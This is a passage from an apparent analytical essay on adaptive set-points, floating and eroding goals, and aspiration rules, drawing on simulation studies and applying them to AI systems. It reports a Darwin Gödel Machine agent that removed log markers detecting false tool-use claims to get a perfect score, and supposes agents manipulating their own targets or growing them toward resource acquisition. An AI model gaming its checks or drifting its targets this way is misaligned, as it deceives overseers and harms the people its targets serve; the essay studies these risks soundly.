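The averages are slightly inconsistent, since gains of 13% and 19% would combine to 32% or 35%, depending on the calculation, not 29%. The benefit of a moving target by itself is also uncertain, because the low end of its range is close to zero. Fixed targets did about as well as moving ones when the food supply was constant, but fell further behind as the supply varied more.

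The additional gain from the social signal is weak evidence about energy targets, because the signal does not change the update rule for energy. The signal is modelled on the hormone oxytocin and rises when agents groom each other. It raises the level of stress at which an agent becomes likely to attack a lower-ranked one, and it makes rank differences matter less when an agent chooses a partner. Khan reports an average of 0.45 for the stress threshold in the harshest world, which looks wrong because the published equation does not let the threshold fall below 0.5. Counting dead agents as zeros could produce such a number.

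### Two ways to keep score

Khan also measured how far the agents were from their targets, but this measure can overstate how well an agent is doing if its target moves. An agent with an energy of 0.4 is 0.3 below a target of 0.7 but only 0.1 below a target of 0.5. The smaller gap also slows the rise of C, so the agent becomes less stressed merely because its target is lower.

Even on this measure, only the agents with the social signal did significantly better than those with fixed targets. The published statistics imply that this test used 27 data points, while the test for length of life used 216.

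Survival is better evidence because changing the target affects it only if the agent behaves differently. Khan measures survival by counting the steps on which an agent's energy is above zero.

It is less clear why a lower target should prolong life. An agent might have an energy level of 0.4, a company level of 0.6 and a company target of 0.8, and perceive food and partners equally. If its energy target is 0.7, it is 0.3 short of energy and 0.2 short of company, so it eats. Lowering the energy target to 0.5 reduces the energy gap to 0.1, so the agent looks for company during a food shortage. Nothing in the published equations makes this agent burn less energy. Agents may live longer because they leave food for others, or because they eat more once the shortage ends and their targets rebound. The stress signal also affects how fast agents move, so a less stressed agent may live longer for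 reasons unrelated to eating. The experiment does not separate these possibilities.

Khan tested fixed targets only at 0.7, so a fixed target of 0.6 or 0.8 might have done as well as the moving one. The results show only that moving the target was better than leaving it at 0.7.

A second control would test Khan's larger claim, which draws on the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster's idea that random disturbances can help a system find more stable arrangements. A researcher could record how one agent's target moved and replay those movements in another agent, regardless of that agent's circumstances. If the second agent lived just as long, variation alone would be helping, but if it died sooner, the match between the target and the conditions would matter. Khan took a decline in the targets' variation over time as a sign that agents were settling on good values, but a target stuck at its lower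 limit also varies little, and in the changing worlds the agents that lived longest had more varied targets.

### The opposite rule also works

*Surprise! Using Physiological Stress for Allostatic Regulation Under the Active Inference Framework* (Khan and Lowe, 2024) describes an agent whose energy target rises under stress. The agent is based on active inference, a neuroscience theory in which agents act to bring about the sensations they expect or prefer. The agent's stress grows when its observations become more surprising and when it is undecided about what to do.

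This agent lives alone in a world without space. Its energy falls by 0.03 a step, a successful meal adds 0.4, and food appears at random on one step in five. It can also explore, which guarantees food on the next step. It feels hungry whenever its energy is below the target, and dies when its energy reaches zero. Khan and Lowe ran four versions ten times each, for 300 steps:

| Version | Energy target | Learns how its actions change its state | Share of the run survived | Average stress |
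|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fixed at 0.7 | no | 41% | 0.27 |
| B | fixed at 0.7 | yes | 68% | 0.35 |
| C | rose to 0.81 | no | 89% | 0.30 |
| D | rose to 0.76 | yes | 96% | 0.41 or 0.49 |

(For version D, the text and the table of results give different averages for stress.)

The reason the moving target helped is clearer here. An agent with full energy becomes hungry after about 6 steps with a target of 0.81, compared with 10 steps with a target of 0.7. If it then finds no food, it has enough energy for another 27 steps instead of 23. This larger reserve is useful when finding food depends on luck. A comparison of versions B and C shows that the moving target improved survival more than learning did. But a fixed target of 0.81 would provide the same reserve, and Khan and Lowe did not test one. They also discarded runs in which food or company appeared fewer than twice in the first 50 steps,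 so the results leave out some of the harshest starts.

The printed update rule complicates the picture, because it does the opposite of what the text describes:

new target = old target / (1 + change in stress)

If stress rises by 0.1, the printed formula lowers a target of 0.7 to about 0.64. The formula may contain a misprint, or the target may have risen because stress fluctuated. When stress goes up by 0.1 and back down by 0.1, the formula gives 0.7/1.1/0.9, or about 0.707. Each such swing raises the target by about 1%, so 15 of them would take it from 0.7 to 0.81. The rule has no anchor to undo this. If the program used the formula as printed, this side effect of the arithmetic could be why the agent built up its reserve.

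Khan reasoned that an agent might manage with less food when food is scarce, and put a minus sign in front of k so that stress lowers the target. Khan and Lowe reasoned that an agent needs a larger store in an uncertain world, so in their model stress raises the target, at least according to the text. Agents lived longer in both models, but the researchers chose the direction of the change, not the agents. Either direction can be sensible, as some animals fatten before a lean season and others save energy during one. The right sign depends on whether an agent can outlast a shortage by using less or only by having stored more.

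A search like the one Singh, Lewis and Barto ran for reward functions could select k, including its sign, but someone would still have to decide what counts as stress. An agent that adjusts its own target under such a rule can move it only in the way its designer specified.

### What adaptation costs

In these simulations, the agent faces no penalty for changing a target. Khan calls this a critical limitation, because most accounts of allostasis include the wear that constant adjustment causes in a body. Khan and Lowe use the average level of stress as a stand-in for this wear and prefer version C to version D, which survived slightly longer but with more stress. However, stress does no damage in their model, so they cannot calculate whether 7 percentage points of survival justify the added stress. Version D also neglected its need for company while keeping its energy above even the raised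 target.

When regulation works well, the extra effort it takes can be hard to see. If a ventilation filter slowly clogs, the controller can hold carbon dioxide at 920 ppm by running the fan harder. The clog doesn't affect the carbon dioxide level until the fan reaches its top speed.

*When Regulation Has Memory* (Ziegler, 2026) starts from the concern that an agent can look stable while the effort of keeping it stable grows. The simulations use a framework from *IRAM-Omega-Q* (2026), in which a controller pushes an agent's internal uncertainty toward a target. The strength of its corrections, called the gain, represents effort. Ziegler raised the target steadily from 0.15 to 0.45, then lowered it again without resetting anything. The agent had no part in changing the target.

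At the same target, the gain was lower when the target was falling than when it was rising. The experiment therefore did not find the steadily growing effort that motivated it, but it did find that the current target does not determine the current effort. Part of this may be delay, because the controller changes its gain a little at each step, so its gain reflects earlier errors. Ziegler changed the target at the same rate in every run. If the difference disappeared when the target changed much more slowly, delay would be the likely explanation.

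A controller that made its corrections before each disturbance also needed less gain, on average, than one that made them afterwards, in all nine combinations of starting gain and disturbance strength. The differences were small, between about 0.0002 and 0.007, compared with starting gains of 0.04 to 0.12. In the least favourable combination, only 63% of the paired runs showed an advantage. A follow-up, *Intermittent Control Is Not Diluted Control* (2026), uses the same measure of effort to study agents that alternate between the two timings.

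None of this work gives the agent a task, so it cannot show what burden the extra gain would impose in practice. Ziegler suggests that in software this burden might appear as more computing steps or slower responses. Engineers could record such quantities alongside the error. They would need both records for a system with a moving target, because a target that shifts towards whatever is easiest to maintain can keep both the error and the effort low.

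### From simulated animals to AI systems

These models show that an agent can benefit from a simple update rule without needing a computationally demanding model of its world. Khan hopes to use such rules in artificial systems for that reason. Such a rule could suit a small robot that must manage its battery in places its designers did not foresee. The robot's energy target, like an animal's, is only a means to keep it running, so moving the target does no harm if the robot runs longer.

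Many targets for AI systems exist to benefit someone other than the system. Suppose a ventilation controller raised its carbon dioxide target whenever its fan could not keep up. It would report a small error and reduce wear on the fan, but the people in the room would breathe worse air. In Khan's experiment, survival provided a check that the moving target could not influence. For the ventilation controller, that check would be a separate measure of the air quality people need. For a chatbot, it might be the judgement of users who do not know the target the system has set itself.

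The simulated animals are also much simpler than the systems people worry about. They have two needs and a few possible actions, and the food in Khan's changing worlds follows a strict timetable that a learning agent with a clock could exploit without changing its target. The experiments didn't include a language model, so they provide no direct evidence on whether one would set sensible targets for itself.

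Above all, Khan's agents cannot learn how their own behaviour moves their targets. The sight of food lowers C, which raises the energy target and makes the agent hungrier. An agent that learned from drive reduction could discover that looking away from food raises its stress and lowers its target towards its present energy, closing the gap without a meal.

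## When does an adaptive target drift away from what was intended?

A target can drift even if the agent never learns to manipulate it. This can happen when the update rule moves the target towards whatever the system has recently achieved. The agent falls slightly short, the rule lowers the target, and the agent falls short of the new target too. After enough rounds, the system is pursuing a target that nobody chose.

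Researchers in system dynamics, a field that models organisations with feedback equations, call such a target a floating goal. In *A Comprehensive Model of Goal Dynamics in Organizations*, Barlas and Yasarcan take the idea from Sterman (2000) and Senge (1990), and call it an eroding goal when persistent failure lowers it. The update rule causes the drift in a floating goal, whereas the language-model agents that drifted in the investment experiments had no such rule.

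### The arithmetic of a floating goal

Suppose a heater tries to hold a room at 20 degrees while a draught cools it by 0.2 degrees at every step. Write x for the temperature and g for the target. At each step,

change in x = b(g − x) + d

change in g = a(x − g)

Here b is how strongly the heater corrects a gap, a is how quickly the target follows the temperature, and d is the disturbance, −0.2. If a is zero, the target is fixed. With b = 0.5, the temperature falls until it is 0.4 degrees below the target. The heater then adds 0.2 degrees a step, which cancels the disturbance, and the room stays at 19.6 degrees.

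Now let a be 0.1. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

change in (g − x) = −(a + b)(g − x) − d

The gap stops changing when it reaches −d/(a + b), or about 0.33 degrees. But a gap that has stopped changing is still a gap, so the target keeps moving towards the temperature, and the temperature keeps falling behind the target. Both move at the rate

ad/(a + b)

which is about 0.033 degrees per step, downwards, for as long as the draught lasts.

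| Step | Temperature with fixed target | Gap | Floating target | Temperature with floating target | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 0 |
| 10 | 19.6 | 0.40 | 19.7 | 19.4 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 19.6 | 0.40 | 16.7 | 16.4 | 0.33 |
| 300 | 19.6 | 0.40 | 10.1 | 9.7 | 0.33 |

An operator who watched only the gap would prefer the heater that lets the room cool below 10 degrees. Updating the target more slowly doesn't solve the problem, because even with a = 0.01 the target still falls by about 0.004 degrees a step.

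The target doesn't recover when the draught stops, either. The heater's corrections and the target's corrections cancel exactly in the weighted average (bg + ax)/(a + b) of the target and the temperature, so only the disturbance can move this average. A 60-step draught lowers it by 2 degrees. Afterwards, the temperature and the target meet at 18 and stay there.

Oliva and Sterman (2001), in *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime*, found the same kind of lasting loss in a model of a lending centre at a large British bank. They fitted the model to the bank's records, supplemented by interviews and observation. In the model, temporary increases in demand led to a permanent fall in service standards and a loss of revenue, because the staff's quality aspirations interacted with the rules for overtime, capacity and handling customers. This is better evidence than an invented room, but the permanent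 fall is a result of the model, not of an experiment on the bank.

Even disturbances that average out to zero can move a floating target far from where it started. Suppose draughts and sunshine typically change the temperature by 1 degree a step, as often up as down. Each step then moves the weighted average by a sixth of that change, and only later chance disturbances can reverse the movement. This is a random walk, so the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of time. The target is typically about 1.7 degrees from 20 after 100 steps and about 17 degrees away after 10,000. With a fixed target, the temperature would keep varying by about 1.2 degrees either way.

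If d is positive, the equations push the target up in the same way.

### A controller that remembers its errors

The slide depends on the heater responding only to the present gap. Many industrial controllers also add up past gaps and push harder as the total grows. If the heater adds k times this accumulated gap to its output, it eventually cancels the draught completely, and the gap closes. By then the accumulated gap is −d/k. The target has moved by −a times that amount, so its total shift is

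ad/k

With k = 0.1, the target falls by 0.2 degrees and stops. Random disturbances now make it fluctuate around a fixed level instead of drifting away.

The accumulated gap implicitly records the original target, because the total fall in the target always equals *a* times that gap. The heater therefore pushes harder the further the target has fallen. A simple restart can erase this record. If the program restarts with the accumulated gap reset to zero but the current target kept, the target falls by another 0.2 degrees, and it falls by the same amount after each further restart.

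The protection also fails if the heater reaches its maximum output (saturation). If the heater can add at most 0.15 degrees a step and a draught removes 0.2, the room loses 0.05 degrees a step whatever the target is. The gap between the room and a fixed target passes 5 degrees after about 100 steps, and somebody will probably notice, but the gap between the room and the floating target levels off at half a degree.

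### When decline becomes acceptable

People's goals can move much as the equation for g describes. HKUST (2012), a research summary from a Hong Kong business school, describes a model in which people revise a goal in proportion to the gap between the goal and their performance. But this effect may be indirect. *How much do people revise their goals* (Theobald et al., 2025) identifies self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can succeed, as the main link between the gap and the revision, so two people who miss a goal by the same amount may change it by different amounts.

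Barlas and Yasarcan simulate a training programme in which managers state a goal but the staff form an implicit goal from their average past performance. Performance starts at 100 and the stated goal is 1,000. The staff accept the stated goal at first, but gradually come to see their past results as normal, and the programme fails. If the average covers a long enough period, the implicit goal can even fall below current performance, because the average still includes earlier, worse results. When the staff give the stated goal half the weight, it anchors their implicit goal, and performance eventually reaches 1,000.

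A search for better options can develop a taste for decline, at least on paper. Wall (2021), in *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing*, simulates companies in which each manager examines options one at a time and takes the first that promises a large enough improvement. How large is large enough depends on an aspiration level, which the manager updates after every period:

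new aspiration = 0.5 × latest change in performance + 0.5 × old aspiration

If the aspiration is 0 and performance drops by 0.04, the new aspiration is −0.02. The manager will then accept an option expected to lower performance by 0.02. If the manager takes such an option and it turns out as expected, the aspiration stays at −0.02, and the company could in principle decline at that rate indefinitely.

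In Wall's simulations, the aspirations swung above and below zero over 250 periods without falling steadily. One likely reason is that a manager who has just made a bad choice has more ways to improve, and taking one of them raises the aspiration again.

It's also hard to blame the moving aspirations for the companies' losses. When the managers' decisions affected one another, companies with moving aspirations ended at about 86% of the best possible performance. Companies whose managers never knowingly accepted a decline reached 89% when the managers compared two options per period, but only 75% when they compared six. Wall attributes the poor results mostly to managers constantly reacting to one another's changes, which happens more when they have more options.

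### Learning to prefer what happens

In active inference, the theory behind Khan and Lowe's agent, a target is a preference, which assigns a probability to each thing the agent might observe. Some researchers let agents learn these preferences from experience. *Active inference* (2019) uses a frozen lake of nine squares to show what can go wrong. A Frisbee lies on one of two squares and there is a hole in the other. Agents with a strong built-in preference for the Frisbee reached it almost every time. Agents with no preferences fell into the hole in about half the episodes, because they could learn where both objects were equally well from either square. If an agent without preferences updates them according to what it encounters, it can come to seek either the Frisbee or the hole.

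A simplified version shows how much depends on early accidents. Suppose the agent counts how often it has ended up at the Frisbee or in the hole, starting each count at one, and chooses between them in proportion to the counts. If it falls into the hole first, the counts are 2 to 1 in favor of the hole, so it chooses the hole next with probability two-thirds. If it falls in again, the probability rises to three-quarters. Later episodes change the proportions less, so the preference eventually settles, unlike a random walk. But the probability of choosing the hole is equally likely to settle at any value from 0 to 1.

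In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) built agents that learn preferences without any reward. The agents became confident in their preferences and acted on them in a constant environment, but stayed uncertain and kept exploring in a changing one. Sajid and colleagues recommend the method for cases where nobody can specify a reward function beforehand. In those cases, the agent has no intended preference to drift from. But a designer who wants the Frisbee already has a preference, and letting the agent learn its own puts the designer's preference at risk for no clear benefit.

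Another frozen-lake experiment shows how far an agent can adapt with its preferences fixed. The Frisbee and the hole swapped places five times in 500 episodes. The agent with fixed preferences for the Frisbee recovered after one episode each time, because it only had to change its belief about where the Frisbee was. The reinforcement-learning agents did badly for about 40 episodes after the first swap. However, the comparison favoured the fixed-preference agent, which knew from the start that there were two possible arrangements, and *Active inference* acknowledges that a more elaborate reinforcement learner might do as well.

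### Baselines that move between generations

A standard can also fall without anyone changing their mind. In *Anecdotes and the Shifting Baseline Syndrome of Fisheries*, Daniel Pauly (1995) argued that each generation of fisheries scientists took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured later losses against that level. The next generation started with smaller stocks and treated those as normal.

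If stocks fall by 20% in each generation of scientists, no scientist sees a loss of more than 20%, but after five generations only a third of the fish remain. Pauly suggested using old accounts to recover earlier baselines. In one such account, a colleague's grandfather was annoyed in the 1920s by bluefin tuna getting caught in his mackerel nets in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden.

Replacing software can have the same effect as replacing scientists. Suppose a company tests every new version of a chatbot against the previous one and allows it to be up to 1% less accurate. Twenty versions in a row could pass the test, with the last 18% less accurate than the original. The company's habit of using the latest version as the standard would be the update rule, even though no line of the program would contain one.

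### Following the wrong signal

A target can also end up in the wrong place because it accurately follows a bad measurement. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, analyse this case with a model from evolutionary biology. Individuals choose between two actions, and in each generation only one of the actions lets them reproduce. The first action is the successful one with probability p. Since everybody faces the same conditions, a lineage (a line of descent) in which everyone makes the same choice will sooner or later die out. A lineage grows fastest if the share f of its members who choose the first action equals p. Any other share reduces its growth per generation by

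loss = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

In Lo and Zhao's numerical example, conditions change so that p rises from 0.4 to 0.6. A lineage that stays at 0.4 has a loss of 0.081. An agent-directed lineage instead generates variants of itself, and an evaluator keeps the best one, which then learns further.

Lo and Zhao prove that if the evaluator has the wrong target, the lineage approaches it just as fast as it would have approached the right one, and that generating more variants only gets it there sooner. If the evaluator's target is 0.5 instead of 0.6, then by the formula the lineage's true loss falls from 0.081 to 0.020 and stops improving. If the target is 0.3, the true loss rises to 0.192, although every measurement the evaluator makes shows progress.

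Natural selection can correct the population if it also contains a lineage that already behaves correctly, because that lineage outgrows the misdirected one. The correction is slow when the error is small. In the long run, the population's loss falls a hundredfold about every 12 generations when the wrong target is 0.3, and about every 114 generations when it is 0.5. Most AI systems have no correctly behaving rival that automatically replaces them, so someone has to compare the results with what people wanted.

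Lo and Zhao give an example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents rewrite their own code and keep the versions that score well. The researchers had added markers to the agents' logs to detect when an agent falsely claimed to have used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers.

An engineer can tell a floating target from one that tracks a bad signal by moving the target by hand and watching what it does, much as Gordon's test pushes a temperature. If the engineer raises the floating target in the heater example by 1 degree, it ends up five-sixths of a degree higher than it otherwise would have. A target that tracks a faulty sensor returns all the way to the value given by the sensor. Running several copies also helps, because random disturbances leave floating targets in different places, while tracking targets end up in the same place. Agreement between copies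 is therefore not evidence that their target is right.

The two faults also need different repairs. A floating target needs something to hold it in place, and a slower update rule at least delays the drift. Neither measure helps a target that follows the wrong signal, which needs a better signal.

### Targets fitted to what people expect

Both faults can occur together when a system learns its target from people. Suppose a landlord installs a heating system that lowers its target until tenants complain. Tenants who have lived in cold flats for years may not complain until the temperature falls below 16 degrees. The system tracks their complaints accurately, but their expectations have adapted to the cold. If they get used to 16, the system can go lower still.

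Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that adjust to what people can get. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster used the idea to argue against judging a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. If people stop wanting what they can't have, a society could satisfy more of their wants by offering them less.

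The economist Amartya Sen made a related objection to measuring well-being by happiness or satisfied desires. People who have been deprived for a long time may learn to take pleasure in small things and stop hoping for more, because this makes their lives bearable. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he discusses a health survey done near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Many widowers said they were in poor or indifferent health, but very few widows did, although widows were particularly deprived. Sen concluded that we should also look at what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can eat enough and avoid preventable disease.

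A designer who sets targets by asking users faces this problem. *Active Inference and Human--Computer Interaction* (2024) predicts that finding out and calibrating people's preferences will need significant research. Sen's argument implies that careful measurement is not enough, because the widows may have accurately reported how they saw their own health. In the heating example, the landlord would also need information that doesn't depend on what tenants are used to, such as how often they fall ill.

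A serious objection to discounting what people say is that outsiders can misjudge their preferences. Someone who has lost their hearing may come to value a life built around sign language, and an outsider who called this preference a symptom of deprivation could easily be wrong. The outsider's own expectations are also shaped by circumstances. Sen's argument gives a designer reason to look for further evidence and to offer people options they have not had, but much less reason to overrule them once they have tried those options.

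### Learning or resignation?

Lowering a target is sometimes right, since an agent that pursues an impossible one can use up nearly all its resources. Herbert Simon, the economist who introduced satisficing, thought in 1955 that falling aspirations were useful because they would eventually make some available option satisfactory. But he also described another response to failure, searching more widely, which he associated with persistence. An agent that lowers its target before it has searched may give up something it could have had.

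One way to distinguish useful adaptation from drift is to check what information changed the target. In the heater example, the floating target falls in response to a draught, which carries no information about the temperature people need. The ventilation rule responds to the price of heating, which someone decided should count. It raises the carbon dioxide target when fresh air becomes more expensive and lowers it again when the price falls.

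Elster proposed checking whether a preference reverses once the obstacle is gone. If the fox wants the grapes again as soon as it can reach them, it had probably only adapted to their being out of reach, whereas a preference based on having tasted them should last. This test works badly for a floating target, because a target that a draught has lowered to 18 degrees stays there after the draught has gone. By Elster's standard, this would suggest that the system had learned something, but the target stays low because the system keeps no record of the earlier, higher one. A better test for a machine is to vary the cause of failure while keeping people's needs the same. If the target falls whatever the cause, the change isn't a response to reasons.

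For people, the line is harder to draw, because a failure can tell them something about their own abilities. *Stretch Goals and the Distribution of Organizational Performance*, by Gary, Yang and colleagues, reports two experiments in which participants ran a simulated business with either moderate or very ambitious goals. The ambitious goals helped a few participants, but many dropped them for lower goals of their own or, when bankruptcy threatened, aimed simply to survive. Some may have correctly judged that the goal was out of reach, while others may have given up on one they could have met. Lowering the goal is not enough to tell these cases apart.

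Managers can also lower a goal temporarily to reach a higher one later. In Barlas and Yasarcan's fullest model, staff lose motivation when a goal seems impossible in the time left. With 200 days available, staff gave up on a fixed goal of 600, made progress towards one of 450 before giving up, and reached one of 400. Barlas and Yasarcan then let the managers adjust the stated goal according to how fast performance was improving. Starting from 900, the managers lowered the goal until performance picked up, then raised it step by step. Performance reached about 500 with 200 days available, and the full 1,000 with 500 days.

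These results depend on an assumed curve for how motivation responds to difficulty, which Barlas and Yasarcan did not fit to data. But whatever the curve, their rule differs from a floating goal because it kept the stated goal at least 45 units above current performance for most of the project, so the goal could never settle at whatever the staff were already doing.

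## When does an adaptive target turn into open-ended growth?

Barlas and Yasarcan's simulated managers kept the stated goal above current performance, with an end point of 1,000. Without that end point, they would have gone on raising the goal. A target can grow without limit in this way even though each of its values is finite and the agent never aims beyond the current target.

### Small steps add up

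Suppose a machine has a target of 100 paperclips, and its update rule raises the target by 2% whenever the machine meets it. The target doubles in 35 rounds, reaches about 724 after 100 rounds, and reaches about 40 billion after 1,000. The objective is homeostatic throughout, since it penalizes one paperclip too many as much as one too few, and the machine stops production when it meets the target and resumes only after the target rises.

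A target that only rises stays bounded only if its increments have a finite sum, so shrinking the increments over time is not always enough. The table compares three rules that start from a target of 10, where n is the round number.

| Rounds | Raise by 2% | Add 1/n | Add 1/n² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.2 | 12.9 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 72.4 | 15.2 | 11.6 |
| 1,000 | 4 billion | 17.5 | 11.6 |
| 1,000,000 | over 8,000 digits | 24.4 | 11.6 |

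A target that rises by 1/n at step n grows without limit, while one that rises by 1/n² never gains more than about 1.64 in total. Both increments shrink towards zero, so an inspector who saw only that the latest increases were tiny could not tell which rule the target was following.

The speed of growth matters as well as the mathematical limit. The 1/n rule takes about 272 million rounds to reach 30, so it would be harmless at one round a day, but a program that completed a round every second would get there in under nine years. A rule with a finite limit can still be dangerous if the limit is far too high.

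If a rule raises the target only after the agent succeeds, the target stops rising when the agent fails. By then the target is just above what the agent can do, so the agent makes as many paperclips as it can and has a reason to acquire more wire and machines. Once it has them, it meets the target and the target rises again. The agent's behaviour is then hard to distinguish from a maximiser's.

### A bounded loop inside a climbing one

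These rules are cases of a more general mechanism with two loops. The inner loop keeps a quantity at its set-point. The outer loop moves the set-point in whichever direction increases some other quantity J, which here stands for a benefit rather than a cost:

new target = old target + k × (slope of J at the old target)

The slope is the amount J gains per unit of increase in the target, and k sets how fast the target moves. If the outer loop is slow enough for the inner loop to keep up, the system's state follows the target towards higher J. The system as a whole then maximises J, even though the inner loop only reduces the gap between the state and the target.

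Whether the target settles or keeps growing depends on the shape of J. In the ventilated room with ten people, a fan speed of Q litres per second carries a penalty of Q units for heating and 10,000/Q units for discomfort. If J is minus the total penalty, its slope is 10,000/Q² − 1. The slope is +3 at 50 litres per second, so the target rises, and −0.75 at 200, so the target falls. At 100 the slope is zero and the target settles.

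If the designer leaves the heating bill out of J, the slope becomes 10,000/Q², which is positive at every speed. With k = 10, a fan target that starts at 100 rises by 10 in the first round and reaches about 315 after 100 rounds and about 670 after 1,000. Each step is smaller than the last, but the rule never stops raising the target. An engineer who tested only the inner controller would find no fault, because it holds every target it receives.

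An upper limit on the benefit, J, does not guarantee a limit on the target. In this example, J is minus the discomfort, so it can never exceed zero. The target still climbs forever, because a little more air always brings J a little closer to zero.

Engineers build outer loops of this kind on purpose and call the method extremum-seeking control. The controller nudges the set-point up and down, measures the effect on J, and moves in the better direction. The controller doesn't need a formula for J. At 50 litres per second, slowing the fan to 45 brings the total cost to about 267 and speeding it up to 55 brings it to about 237, so the controller raises the set-point. At 100, the same nudges give almost equal costs, so the set-point stays near 100. The method suits processes whose best set-point moves, provided that J has a peak.

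An outer loop can also consist of people. Suppose a company tells a chatbot to keep each user's daily use near 20 minutes, and raises that figure whenever the last increase brought in more revenue. Revenue is then J, and the number in the instructions is a poor predictor of eventual daily use.

### How "good enough" becomes the best

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996), in *Case-Based Optimization*, prove that even an agent that accepts whatever is good enough, rather than looking for the best, ends up choosing the best option almost all the time if it updates its aspiration level by a suitable rule.

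Their agent chooses repeatedly from a list of options that pay out at random, like slot machines with different odds. It scores each option by subtracting its current aspiration level H from every payoff it has received from that option and adding up the results. Untried options score zero. The agent picks the option with the highest score. If any option has paid more than H on average, its score is positive and the agent does not try new ones. If every option it has tried has averaged less than H, their scores are negative and it tries a new one.

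The aspiration level moves towards the best average payoff so far:

new H = α × old H + (1 − α) × best average payoff

where α lies between 0 and 1. Gilboa and Schmeidler call this part of the rule "realistic", and it is not enough on its own. Suppose one option always pays 5 and another always pays 8. The agent starts with an aspiration of 4 and happens to try the first option. Its aspiration climbs towards 5 without passing it, so the agent stays satisfied and never discovers the 8.

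The rule must therefore also be "ambitious". In certain rounds, the aspiration jumps to a fixed amount above the best average. If that amount is 1, the aspiration jumps to 6, the familiar option's score turns negative, and the agent tries the other one. It receives 8, and its aspiration starts to climb towards 8. Gilboa and Schmeidler require the jumps to continue forever but become rare enough that their share of all rounds shrinks to zero. Then, with probability 1, the share of rounds in which the agent chooses the best option tends to 1, whatever its initial aspiration.

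A high starting aspiration can replace the jumps. At an aspiration of 20, the two options fall short by 15 and 12. If the aspiration stayed there, the agent would choose the worse option about 44% of the time and the better one about 56%, so it would learn about both. As the aspiration sinks towards 8, the better option's share approaches 100%. This version is less reliable because the starting aspiration has to be set high enough before the agent knows the payoffs.

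The theorem describes a search for the best item on a finite list, not unlimited growth. The jumps never end and are all the same size, so they would add up to infinity if the aspiration never fell back. But it falls after each jump towards what the agent has achieved, and in the example it never goes above 9.

The result still weakens the argument that an agent can be trusted because it satisfices. In the long run this agent behaves like a maximiser, and with the jumping rule it also keeps returning to every option, including the worst. This does no lasting harm in the model, because a bad payoff doesn't affect later rounds, but outside the model trying a destructive option even once could cause lasting harm.

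The theorem also requires the list to stay finite and the odds to stay the same. Gilboa and Schmeidler note that with infinitely many options, the agent would keep trying new ones indefinitely. They expected a similar result to hold if the agent also used its experience with one option to judge similar ones, as a seller who has charged $20 can guess what would happen at $20.01. Guerdjikova (2008) shows that in general it does not. With some measures of similarity, the agent eventually chooses only options at the extremes of the range, though changes to the similarity measure and the aspiration rule can fully or nearly restore the result. An agent may also be able to add to its own list. If it can build a second factory and then a third, the best available option keeps improving and the aspiration rises with it.

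### Dissatisfaction as a learning aid

Ambition forces Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent to explore. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, used simulations to find out when dissatisfaction helps an agent learn. Like Singh, Lewis and Barto, they searched for the reward function that produced the most success by the designer's measure. It had three parts:

reward = w₁ × r + w₂ × (r − Q) + w₃ × (r − ρ)

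Here r is the designer's score: 1 for food, −1 for poison and 0 elsewhere. Q is the value the agent has learned to expect from its action, so the second part models habituation. ρ is the aspiration level, so the third part models comparison with a standard. Dubey and colleagues tried 1,330 combinations of the weights, along with a range of aspiration levels.

On a grid of 49 squares, agents that learned only from comparing rewards with an aspiration level scored an average of 2,097 in 2,500 steps, while agents with the ordinary reward scored 1,322. With an aspiration of 0.9 and a weight w₃ of 0.4, each empty square gave a reward of 0.4 × (0 − 0.9) = −0.36, so the agent avoided squares it had already visited and found the food sooner. This dissatisfaction helped even more when the food moved every 1,250 steps. Over 5,000 steps, agents with both habituation and comparison scored 2,846, while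 the ordinary agents scored 840 because they had learned to value the old food square so highly that they were slow to leave it.

Higher aspirations did not always help. In a larger grid where each meal sent the agent back to its starting square, a fixed aspiration eventually led agents to avoid the food. Lowering it by 10% halfway through their lives improved their scores. In another test, where agents chose among ten options that gave almost the same reward, comparison did not help and left the agents with lower rewards by their own measure.

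The clearest example of a target that keeps growing comes from a test with ten options whose average payoffs drifted at random. The best schedule that Dubey and colleagues found raised the agent's aspiration by 0.005 at every step, whether or not the agent had met it. Agents on this schedule scored 34,609 over 5,000 steps, about 7% more than ordinary agents, while their aspiration rose from 1.5 to 26.5. Given the size of the random steps, the best option would typically pay only about 11 by the end, so the agents fell further and further short of their aspiration.

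The gain probably doesn't depend on a target that grows for ever. If an agent last tried an option 100 steps ago, the value it remembers was based on an aspiration 0.5 lower than the present one. The option therefore looks 0.5 better than it otherwise would, which encourages the agent to try it again. A designer could get nearly the same behaviour without an aspiration level by giving each option a bonus of 0.005 for every step since the agent last tried it. For this test, Dubey and colleagues also considered only steady rises of 0 to 0.2 per step, in increments of 0.005, so the winning rate was the smallest rise above zero that they considered. They did not try an aspiration that could fall.

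### The treadmill

Dubey and colleagues treat an agent's reward as a crude stand-in for happiness, and in most of their environments the agents that scored highest were moderately unhappy. They connect this with the hedonic treadmill, people's tendency to return to their usual level of happiness after good or bad events. *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Daswani and Leike, 2015) formalizes the idea by defining happiness as the difference between how well things turn out and how well the agent expected them to turn out, including any change in its prospects. An agent with perfect knowledge of its world therefore has an average happiness of zero, however much reward that world provides.

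A treadmill of this kind does not by itself cause growth. Suppose an agent's income rises from 5 to 8, and its expectation starts at 5 and closes 30% of the remaining gap in each round. The pleasant surprise is 3 at first, then 2.1, then 1.47, and soon almost nothing. The expectation levels off at 8, and nothing in this rule makes the agent pursue 11. The agent would have a reason to pursue 11 if the surprise itself were its reward, because once the surprise faded, only a further rise in income would bring more reward.

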